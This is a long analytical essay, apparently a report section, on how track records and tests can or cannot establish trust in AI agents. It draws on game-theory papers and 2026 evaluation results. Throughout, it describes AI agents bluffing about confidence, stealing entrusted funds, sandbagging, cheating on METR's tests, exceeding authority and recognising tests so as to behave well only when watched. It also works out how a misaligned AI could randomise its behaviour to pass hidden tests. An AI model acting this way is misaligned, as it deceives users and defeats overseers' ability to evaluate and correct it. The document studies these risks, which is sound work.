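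Here it matters whether δ is low because the seller is impatient or because it may soon be gone, though in most reputation models it does not. Where sellers are short-lived, a short record is normal, and buyers can give newcomers the benefit of the doubt. Buyers as a group lose little when records are erased, since they rarely meet an opportunist, and sellers bear most of the loss.

The suspicion arises only because buyers don't know the seller's age. A developer usually announces a model's release date, so a customer who is shown two weeks of results from an agent that has been on sale for a year can ask why the rest are missing.

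A seller can discard its whole record by changing its name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large population whose members meet at random, live for a limited time, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. In their model, much cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this. Honest newcomers must accept the same treatment because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who are starting again.

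The dues may have to be high. In the trust game from the previous section, the seller earned 1 a month from honesty and could gain an extra 4 by cheating once. If it can return under a new name after cheating, it loses only the profit from the months in which it pays its dues. With a monthly δ of 0.992, a little over four months without profit are enough to deter it. At the effective δ of 0.84, it takes about eight months. That is longer than the average system lasts, so an honest newcomer would probably be replaced before it finished paying its dues.

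### An agent that can cash in its reputation

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply these ideas to AI agents that handle other people's money. Some systems now being built for such agents, like the ERC-8004 registry on the Ethereum blockchain, record public feedback about an agent without tying the agent to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. The paper is theoretical, with numerical illustrations but no data from real agent markets.

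An agent's reputation in this model has a level, which is its average score, and a maturity, which is the amount of recent evidence behind the score. Both run from 0 to 1. Customers give an agent more business when either is higher, and a good score brings in more business when more evidence supports it. In the numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with a perfect score but a maturity of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume.

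In each period, the agent can work honestly, earning a fee on its volume and deciding how much to spend on quality, or it can steal a share of what customers have entrusted to it, pay a reset cost and start again with a poor reputation. In the baseline case, the fee is 6% of volume, the share is 70%, the reset cost is 5% of the maximum volume, and the agent restarts with a level and maturity of 0.01.

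A better reputation therefore gives the agent both more to lose and more to steal. These effects are easiest to compare when reputation changes very slowly. Stealing brings in 0.70 per unit of volume once, while honest work brings in 0.06 every period, which is worth 0.06/(1 − δ) today. (The paper writes β for δ.) The two amounts are equal when δ is about 0.914. A better reputation makes honesty more attractive when δ is above that value and theft more attractive when it is below, so an impatient agent may be safest when few people trust it.

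The table applies the paper's formulas for this slow-changing case. The last column covers staking, where the agent deposits a sum proportional to its volume and forfeits it if it steals. The figures assume that the agent loses 3% of the deposit's value per period because it can't use the money elsewhere.

| δ per period | Value of honest fees, per unit of volume | Volume above which the agent steals | Deposit that prevents this |
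|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.375 | 14% of the maximum | 34% of volume |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 45% of the maximum | 8% of volume |
| 0.992 | 7.50 | none | none needed |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 would pass any trial in which customers gave it less than 45% of the maximum business, and would steal once they gave it more. Its record up to that point would be genuine. Starting small, as partners do in the models from the first section, exposes such an agent only if the stakes in the trial are high enough to tempt it.

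A higher reset cost has much the same effect as a deposit. At a δ of 0.9, raising the cost from 5% to about 11% of the maximum volume removes the temptation to steal, and at 0.84 the cost has to be about 33%. If restarting is free, the agent steals at either δ, regardless of its reputation.

Deposits make honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show that when the required deposit rises, an agent that stays honest never spends more on quality and may spend less. If the money could earn more than 1 − δ per period elsewhere, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to steal at some reputations, although under the paper's assumptions it never makes theft the best choice where honesty was better before. The two parts of reputation also affect quality differently. An agent with a high score has less to gain from raising it further and may spend less on quality, while an agent with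 a mature record has more reason to keep its score up.

The paper also compares an agent that must restart under a new identity with one that keeps its old identity. Stealing is generally the best choice at fewer reputation levels when the agent must restart. This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick, for whom new names are the problem, because in both models the size of the cheat's loss is what deters cheating. If a score moves only a thousandth of the way towards each new rating, a single theft lowers it by 0.1%, and an agent that keeps its name keeps nearly all its business. A rating system that averages over a long past gives customers better evidence about ordinary quality, but it may do little to deter a single serious betrayal.

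All these figures depend on how long a period is. Gatta and colleagues note that δ is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. An agent that does many small jobs and never holds much money at once has little to steal compared with its future fees. Customers can therefore reduce the temptation to steal by limiting how much the agent controls at once, even if they can't change how patient it is.

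### What survives a change of version

The company from the first section faces a different kind of reset, because its agent's record can end without any misconduct when the developer retires the model. Suppose a version is available for 12 months. The company adopts it two months after release, tests it for one month, and needs the last two months to test the successor and switch over. That leaves seven months in which it can use what it learned. If the version is available for only six months, one month is left. The eight-month trial needed to distinguish a 99.9% success rate from 99.99% would leave no time in either case.

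The old record still helps after a switch. Suppose the company is 95% sure that its agent succeeds 99.9% of the time rather than 99%, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the new version matches the old one. If it doesn't match, the company is back to even odds. Its confidence in the new version is then 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or 81.5%. It needs 162 tasks without a failure to get back to 95%, about half the 326 it would need from scratch. To distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%, it needs about 1,620 tasks instead of 3,270, which still takes almost four months.

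So at 70%, the old record saves half the trial. But it is hard to know whether 70% is right. A customer that has tested several successive versions on the same tasks can estimate how often a change of version altered the results. That estimate is much better for common failures than for rare ones, and it is close to a guess for behaviour nobody has seen yet. If the company skips the new trial and carries its confidence forward, that confidence falls to 72% after the next replacement and keeps falling towards 50%.

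Customers may also judge the developer, whose name outlasts its models, and this can greatly increase what it stands to lose. For the developer with an effective δ of 0.84, future profits of 1 a month from its present model are worth 5.4 today. Profits from the next model are worth about 6, and those from all later models, including the next, about 119. Suppose the developer could gain 10 by secretly running a cheaper system. If customers judge each model separately, it loses only 5.4 and is better off cheating. If they also refuse to buy the next model, it loses about 11.4 and is better off honest. Honesty would also be more profitable if all customers abandoned the present model and just 4% of them refused to buy any later one.

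For this to work, customers have to connect the new model with the old one's failures, which takes the kind of search that Liu's customers have to pay for. Retiring a model can also hide a bad record, much as erasing a bad review does. In Pei's model an honest seller never erases reviews, so buyers who could see that a review had been erased would know the seller wasn't honest. But honest AI developers routinely retire models, so a customer can learn little from the disappearance of a model with a poor record. The customer would need to see the old results, which somebody has to keep.

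A developer's reputation is also better evidence of how the developer will behave than of what goals a new model will have. It can give customers reason to expect that the developer will keep running the model it sold and fix the faults they report. But a new model comes from new training, which can produce goals the developer didn't intend, even when the developer has every reason to protect its reputation. The developer's fear of losing future sales restrains the AI only if the AI also cares about those sales.

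## A language model that reports its own confidence to a user

An AI agent can tell its user before each task how likely it is to succeed. If these reports were honest and accurate, they would save a lot of testing. The company with one month of results could check only the tasks its agent was unsure about, instead of checking thousands to measure a small failure rate. But an agent that gains from getting work has a reason to sound confident, and the user can judge its reports only from another track record, which compares its past reports with the results.

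### Advisers and workers who want a good name

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile adviser may do the same, telling the truth in small matters so that the client will believe a lie in a large one. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models, a period of building trust typically comes before the exploitation that destroys it.

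One response is to control the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a variant in which the person receiving the advice has the hidden motive. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes in the best equilibria start small, as in Watson's model, and grow at a pace that leaves a biased party indifferent at each step between revealing its bias and waiting. A greater conflict makes the first stakes smaller and the growth faster, so most of the important decisions come late.

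In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns (1999), the worker has no hidden motive, unlike Sobel's adviser, and knows no more about their own ability than employers do. Employers estimate ability from results and pay accordingly, so the worker makes an extra effort to look able. Suppose ability varies as much between workers as luck does between months. An extra unit of output in the first month then raises the worker's pay by 1/2 in the second month, 1/3 in the third, and so on. With a monthly discount factor δ of 0.84, these raises are worth 1.18 today. An extra unit in the eleventh month, when employers already have ten results, is worth only 0.33. For a nearly myopic worker, with a δ of 0.1, an extra unit is worth only 0.05 even in the first month.

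Employers who understand that workers try harder during a trial allow for the extra effort and still judge ability correctly, but an employer who doesn't will expect too much from a worker who did well. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of Holmström's mathematics in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

### The rules of the Confidence Game

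*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) combines both problems in a model of an AI agent whose user knows neither how honest nor how able it is. In each of two rounds, the agent privately learns its true chance of success and reports a figure to the user. In the numerical version, the true chance is 85% on an easy task and 15% on a hard one, and the agent must report one of these two figures. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy.

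The user then chooses whether to delegate the task. A completed task is worth 1 to her. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort costs her 0.50, leaving her with 0.50. If she delegates, she pays the agent a fee of 0.10, which it keeps even if it fails. She should therefore delegate only if the chance of success is above 60%. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever it expects will earn it the most in fees.

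The user sees whether the agent succeeds at a task only if she delegates it. The agent's record therefore leaves out every task she does herself, and an agent that predicts it will fail can keep the failure off its record by reporting low confidence.

Arghal and colleagues use δ in the opposite sense from the previous sections. Their δ is the weight on the present fee and 1 − δ is the weight on the later one, so a high δ means an impatient agent. The ratio κ = δ/(1 − δ) is the present fee's weight relative to the later one's. They suggest treating the second round as a stand-in for all the agent's later business. If that business brings in a steady income, their δ is one minus the discount factor used in the previous sections. The developer with an effective discount factor of 0.84 would then have a δ of 0.16 and a κ of 0.19.

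### Why honest reporting breaks down

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, provided that the players never play a final-round equilibrium when another would be better for both. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, she would take a high report as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

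In the last round, a strategic agent has no later fee to lose, so it reports high confidence on every task if this can get it the work. The user may still delegate if enough high-confidence reports come from easy tasks. If she thinks the agent is as likely to be able as not, she delegates only if she also thinks it is at least 44% likely to be honest. Below that, she does the work herself whatever the agent reports.

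### How much one failure costs the agent

The first round depends on whether the user would still trust the agent after a failure. Arghal and colleagues call a reputation fragile if, assuming strategic agents bluff on every hard task, the user would still trust the agent after a success but not after a failure. A reputation is fragile, for example, if the user initially thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest and 70% likely to be capable.

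A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff or truthfully report low confidence. Measured in units of the later fee, a bluff earns κ now and keeps the later fee only if the agent happens to succeed, which has a probability ρ⁻ of 15%, so the expected total is κ + 0.15. A truthful low report earns nothing now. But if all strategic agents bluff, only honest ones report low confidence, so a user who sees a low report concludes that the agent is honest, and the agent secures the later fee, worth 1. Bluffing on every hard task is therefore the equilibrium if κ is above 1 − ρ⁻, or 0.85, which corresponds to a discount factor below about 0.54.

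Below the threshold, strategic agents bluff on some hard tasks but not all of them in equilibrium. If they never bluffed, the user would again blame failures on bad luck, so an agent could bluff without losing her trust. They therefore bluff at the rate where one failure leaves her indifferent between trusting the agent again and not. With the beliefs above, that rate is 47% of hard tasks, and her beliefs then change as follows.

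| What the user sees in the first round | Chance the agent is honest | Chance it is able | Does she accept a high report next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% | |
| High report, then success | 49% | 89% | Yes |
| High report, then failure | 27% | 66% | Undecided |
| Low report, so she does the task | 65% | 37% | Yes |

Reporting low confidence makes the agent look more honest but less able, while reporting high confidence and then succeeding has the opposite effect. A user who kept a single score for the agent would miss that its apparent honesty and ability had changed in opposite directions.

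An undecided user can forgive a failure with some probability α, in which case the agent's expected payoff from bluffing is κ + 0.15 + 0.85α. The agent is indifferent between bluffing and telling the truth when this equals 1, so α = 1 − κ/0.85. The user therefore forgives 94% of failures when κ is 0.05, 61% when it is 0.33 and only 4% when it is 0.82. A more patient agent loses more if the user stops trusting it, so a smaller risk of that is enough to offset the gain from bluffing.

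The agent's patience appears only in this equation. The bluffing rate depends on the user's beliefs and the odds of success, because it must be set so that a failure leaves her undecided. Making the agent more patient therefore changes how often she forgives but leaves the bluffing rate at 47%. With some other beliefs, she instead refuses some agents that have just reported low confidence, but the bluffing rate still does not vary with patience below the threshold.

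When the user's trust is stronger, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future. Suppose she thinks the agent 90% likely to be honest and 70% likely to be able. Even if strategic agents always bluff, a failure lowers her belief in its honesty only to 67%, which is still enough for her to delegate next time, so the agent loses nothing by bluffing. Arghal and colleagues call this a robust reputation. In a third, narrow range of beliefs, the agent loses her trust after any high report she accepts, whatever the outcome, and it bluffs every time only if κ is above 1.

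If an agent will be replaced after one more task, the later fee is a single payment, so even a perfectly patient agent has a κ of 1. That is above 0.85, so an agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on every hard task. In this two-round game, a long future reduces bluffing only if the agent's reputation is weak enough for a failure to hurt it, and it never eliminates bluffing. In the earlier theorems, by contrast, a long future gave patient sellers a strong reason to behave well.

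Strategic agents may also report low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user treats low confidence as a better sign than high confidence. Honest agents make that interpretation harder to justify because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that the user can interpret reports this way only if she thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest. If she thinks the chance is 30%, strategic agents would have to report high confidence at least 43 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

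### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent. They combined 25 pairs of user beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability with four weights on the present. In each of the 100 cases, they presented an easy task 20 times and a hard one 20 times. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so the model did not have to estimate it. The model had to state the fee it expected in each round from each possible report, and then choose which report to give.

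The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, according to the prompt, it would probably fail. It did so on 98% of easy tasks, so nearly all its misreports overstated its confidence. The table gives its average bluffing rate on hard tasks, with the equilibrium rate in brackets.

| Weight on the present (κ) | Fragile reputation | Robust reputation | User would not delegate if all strategic agents bluffed |
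|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (0.05) | 57% (57%) | 55% (100%) | 38% |
| 0.25 (0.33) | 59% (57%) | 64% (100%) | 50% |
| 0.45 (0.82) | 53% (57%) | 58% (100%) | 46% |
| 0.65 (1.86) | 69% (100%) | 75% (100%) | 53% |

For fragile reputations, bluffing stayed roughly level below the threshold and then jumped by 12 percentage points, as the theory predicts. But it also jumped by 16 points for robust reputations, where the theory predicts no change. Only one of the four weights lies above the threshold, so the experiment shows that bluffing rose somewhere between weights of 0.45 and 0.65, but not whether it rose at the predicted 0.46.

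The close match for fragile reputations below the threshold is also weaker than it looks, because the equilibrium rate ranges from 14% to 93% across the nine pairs of beliefs behind those averages, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. When Arghal and colleagues compared pairs of belief states of the same kind, the model bluffed more in the state where more bluffing was predicted in 8 of 16 cases, no better than chance.

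When the model's stated fee forecasts favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But its forecasts were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. With a robust reputation, it expected only 44% of the next fee, although that fee was safe. A model that predicted the user better would have bluffed more in those cases, so greater skill at forecasting users could make confidence reports less honest.

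The incentives in this experiment came entirely from the prompt, which told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its reports need not be true and that it should maximise its fees. The 56% therefore measures how often the model bluffed when its instructions made bluffing profitable, not how often it misleads ordinary users. The bluffing rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model bluffed more as the weight on the present rose but hardly responded to its reputation for honesty. When the model also had to state how it expected the user to act, this pattern reversed.

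### Reports on real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues had the model judge its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, and collected 1,088 pairs of answers. The model was already overconfident when asked plainly, with an average stated confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points.

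Exaggeration accounts for only part of the increase in the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Stated confidence rose by 3.5 percentage points and accuracy fell by 6.1, so nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. It fell by about as much when they shortened the game prompt, removed its limit on answer length, or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

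The stronger result is that the model's stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When the model stated a confidence of 0.90 or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it. By Bayes' rule, the model was about 2.5 times as likely to state such confidence when it was right as when it was wrong outside the game, but only 1.4 times as likely inside it. In more than half of its reports in the game, the model claimed complete certainty.

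A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its ability when it has no incentive to bluff. *Nudgeability* (2026) tested how open-weight models decide whether to answer a problem themselves or hand it to a tool. In all 18 experiments, models were more likely to use the tool after a sentence of doubt was added to their reasoning than after a sentence of confidence was added, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But whether a model's choice changed on a given problem had little to do with whether it could have solved that problem unaided.

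### What bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues combined the reporting rates from the first experiment with their model of the user to estimate her losses. A naive user, who takes every report at face value, loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% (about 48% of the potential gain) is unrecoverable for any user, because the agent gives the same high report on easy tasks and many hard ones. Even a user who knows how often the agent bluffs can't tell which tasks are which. She could recover the rest, about 20% of the potential gain, by allowing for the bluffing, provided she is right about how many agents are honest and able.

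A naive user loses less when more of the agents are able. If all agents are strategic, she does better than she would with no agent only if at least 64% of them are able. Her loss is 562% of the potential gain if none are able, which leaves her far worse off than working alone. It falls to 36% of that gain if all are. A user who knows that agents bluff but underestimates their ability does worse than the naive user once more than about 73% of agents are able.

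For these estimates, Arghal and colleagues assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, as the theory predicts. They measured only the first round, and about two thirds of the naive user's loss falls in the second. They also assume that the user is myopic, so she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. A patient user might do so, accepting a few early failures to make better decisions later, but she would have little time to benefit in a two-round game.

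### Incentives that come from training

An agent could acquire similar incentives in training, without any instruction to earn fees. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that earns one reward for accurate confidence reports and another for acting without human approval. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If this were the only reward, the agent would do best to report its true chance of success. But suppose a system lets the agent act alone whenever it reports at least 90%. If its true chance of success is 70%, claiming 90% worsens its expected score by 0.2², or 0.04. If acting alone adds more than 0.04 to its reward, the agent does best to claim 90%.

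Lovén and colleagues prove that if an agent cannot do some tasks reliably, it cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without approval. In their experiment, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. The results matched all five of their predictions, and they repeated the experiment on two more families of open-weight models. They propose two remedies, commitment and role separation. Both keep the agent useful and its reports accurate, but the agent is no longer fully autonomous.

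The number of results needed to detect exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size. Suppose the company starts with even odds on whether its agent's reports of 90% confidence are accurate. If the agent succeeds on 85% of those tasks, the company needs about 240 results on average to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the agent is exaggerating. At 20 such tasks a day, that takes 12 working days. If the agent succeeds on 89% of them, the company needs about 5,450 results. Collecting those would take 13 months, but the version in the previous section was available for only 12.

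## Tests that an AI cannot tell from real work

A misaligned system that can recognise tests will pass them just as an honest one would, so even a year of testing leaves the company as unsure of its agent as it was on the first day. A longer record can help only if the system can't tell the tests from real work.

### Hiding which task is real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer deciding whether to release an AI that may be misaligned. If the developer releases the AI, the developer gains G if it does its task well and loses 1 if it does it badly. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the developer. A misaligned AI loses 1 by working well in real use and gains R by working badly. If the developer doesn't release the AI, both get 0.

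The developer can't punish the AI or limit what it does after release, but can first run N tests that look exactly like the real task. The AI understands this arrangement but doesn't remember earlier runs, which game theorists call imperfect recall, so it can't tell whether its current task is a test. A developer can create this condition by starting many copies of an AI from the same state, though it would be a strange assumption to make about a person.

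Since every run looks the same to the AI, it can't plan to pass the tests and misbehave afterwards. It can only choose a probability γ of working well each time. An aligned AI always works well. Suppose the developer releases the AI only if it works well in all N tests. A misaligned AI that always works badly is never released, while one that always works well is released but then loses 1. A misaligned AI therefore does best to work well only some of the time, which gives it a chance of passing every test and then working badly in real use.

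The AI passes all N tests with probability γᴺ and can then expect a payoff of R(1 − γ) − γ, so its overall expected payoff is γᴺ(R − (R + 1)γ). This is highest when γ = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)). If R is 1 and there is one test, the best γ is 25%, and the chance of passing is also 25%. With five tests, the best γ rises to 42%, but the AI has to pass all five, which happens only 1.3% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for larger values of R.

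| Gain from misbehaving in use (R) | Passes 1 test | Passes 10 tests | Passes 50 tests | Tests needed to bring this below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.04% | almost never | 6 |
| 9 | 45% | 13% | 0.2% | 35 |
| 99 | 50% | 35% | 22% | 359 |

The number of tests needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to what the system can gain from misbehaving in use. If the company ran 20 tests a day, it would need about two working days if R is 9 and about 18 working days if R is 99. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. If R is 9, ten clean tests reduce this to 1.5%, and fifty reduce it to 0.02%. If the agent could recognise the tests, the chance would stay at 10%.

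In the first section, a patient bad type could behave well through a month of checking because it knew when the checking would end. Here it can't plan that way because it doesn't know when the tests are over. Its horizon still affects R, though, so an AI that expects to be replaced soon is easier to screen out. Suppose misbehaving earns an AI 1 a month for as long as it stays in use, starting a month after release. At a monthly δ of 0.992, this is worth 124, and the developer needs about 450 tests to bring the AI's chance of passing below 1%. With a 15% monthly chance of replacement, it is worth only 5.4, and 22 tests are enough.

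That conclusion assumes that the AI doesn't care what replaces it. Chen and colleagues leave retraining out of their model, but they note that a misaligned AI might be less careful to behave well if it expected the developer to replace it, after it failed, with another AI that had similar goals.

### Screening and disciplining

Hidden tests also affect how a misaligned AI behaves if it gets through. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining, as opposed to screening, which keeps misaligned AIs out. With an R of 9 and 50 tests, a misaligned AI that gets through works well 88% of the time. This rate also applies to the real task, because the AI can't tell it from the tests.

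Which is better for the developer depends on G and R. The developer breaks even on an AI that works well with probability 1/(G + 1). A misaligned AI would rather not be used than work well more than R/(R + 1) of the time. If G is 0.1 and R is 9, the developer needs the AI to work well about 91% of the time, but a misaligned AI will do so at most 90% of the time. No misaligned AI is then worth releasing, and the developer can do no better than screen them all out. The same is true whenever R is at most 1/G.

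If G is 1, the developer needs only 50%. The developer then gains by running many tests, setting the pass mark slightly below 90%, and releasing any AI that passes. A misaligned AI will aim just above the pass mark, so it will almost certainly pass and then work well about 90% of the time. If the initial chance of misalignment is 10%, the developer can expect to earn about 0.98, compared with 0.90 from perfect screening.

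To get the higher figure, the developer has to commit to the pass mark in advance. An AI that worked well 80% of the time would miss the mark but still be worth releasing, so a developer free to decide afterwards would release it. If a misaligned AI expects this, it has no reason to work well at all. Without commitment, the developer can earn no more than perfect screening would bring. A developer in a hurry for revenue would find this commitment especially hard to keep.

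Screening doesn't depend on such a promise. When no misaligned AI is worth releasing, a single bad result is reason enough for the developer to reject the AI, and a long enough series of good results is reason to release it.

### Random test numbers and revealing clues

A developer could also let the AI remember every test but draw the number of tests at random, so that any task might be the real one. Suppose the developer draws a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and releases the AI after that many clean tests. If R is 9, a misaligned AI does best to work badly on the first task. Whichever task it picks in advance for its first lapse, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the task is the real one. Waiting doesn't improve this chance, and the AI might do good work in real use first. It therefore avoids being caught in testing only if the developer draws 0, which happens 1% of the time.

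But a developer who draws 0 must release an AI without learning anything about it, knowing it will work badly if it is misaligned. A developer who wasn't already willing to release it untested would do better to break the rule and keep testing.

A similar problem arises at the other end of the range. After 99 tests, the AI knows that the next task must be real, and a misaligned AI will certainly do it badly. The developer has seen only good work, which both types would have produced, so the suspicion is as high as at the start. A developer who foresees this won't release the AI at that point. The previous task then becomes the last one that could be real, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier task in turn, as it did for the chain store. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, tests that the AI remembers don't help the developer, who can do no better than decide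 based on the initial suspicion alone.

Even with memory removed, tests may contain clues that let an AI tell them from real work. Chen and colleagues show that a developer can still screen almost perfectly, given enough tests, if every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in some of the tests. Suppose some feature is always present in real work but in only 1% of tests. A misaligned AI loses nothing by working well whenever the feature is missing, so 99 in 100 tests are wasted. At an R of 9, it takes about 5,000 tests instead of 50 to reduce the AI's chance of passing to about 0.2%, which would take the company a year at 20 tests a day. If the feature never appears in tests, no number of tests is enough.

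The developer must also be able to simulate the task and grade the result. Chen and colleagues point out that this may be hardest for the most valuable work, which involves long-term planning.

### Why skill is harder to fake

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presents a theory of how to set rewards and permissions for AI agents. The theory assumes that an agent can hide an ability during a test but can't fake one it lacks. A high score on a sound test therefore shows ability, whatever the agent's motives. A low score may reflect either a lack of ability or sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

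In one model, a developer sets an agent's permissions according to its test results. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the developer does as well as if it knew every agent's type, because the badly aligned agents can't pass the tests that lead to wider permissions. If more capable agents are worse aligned, the developer would want to restrict the ones that score well, which gives them a reason to score badly. The tests then don't help the developer set permissions, and it can do no better than give every agent the same ones.

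*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to relationships over time, where the prospect of wider permissions later can reward an agent for what it reveals or does now. That prospect is worth less to an agent that its developer will soon replace.

If a weak system can't fake skill on a sound test, it can only falsely appear skilled on an unsound one. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search test and obtained its answers. The independent evaluator METR (2026) had a larger problem of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

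METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this the model's "time horizon", which doesn't refer to how far ahead anyone plans. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

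| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. It had to rely instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

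METR saw the cheating as partly reassuring about alignment. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents from its own use of the model, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought a conventional test before release couldn't settle whether they had, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

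According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. So far, these agents resemble Carlsmith's reward-seeking AI, which an honest test can expose, more than the schemer that waits. But a schemer that was waiting successfully would not have caused any incidents for METR to count.

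### Whether models recognise tests

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with far fewer visible faults. OpenAI had tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed their authorisation. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference could reflect better alignment, recognition of the test, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test.

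The ability to recognize tests has spread quickly. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Research described in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) found that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

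A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so recognition matters less than its effect on behaviour. Anthropic looked for this effect by examining the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect.

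A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. If the runs are independent, a tester who used the sentence would have a 48% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 avoid the shortcut ten times in a row, compared with 1.6% for a tester who didn't. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

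OpenAI's latest measurements show a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Agents did considerably better when told the test's correct purpose and considerably worse when told a wrong one. The gap was largest for the models that most often expressed a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

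These results may be compatible with peralice's, since the added sentence told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which comes close to stating the purpose. The gap Hsu and Arnesen found suggests that some safety tests make models look worse than they are. It isn't a sign of scheming, because a schemer trying to look good would do better in tests than in real use. But a score that depends on the model's guess about the test's purpose is a weak basis for predicting the model's behaviour elsewhere, even if the guess lowers the score.

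One response is to keep models from learning about the tests. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter details of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the text they use to train potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument and needs experiments.

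### Replaying real conversations

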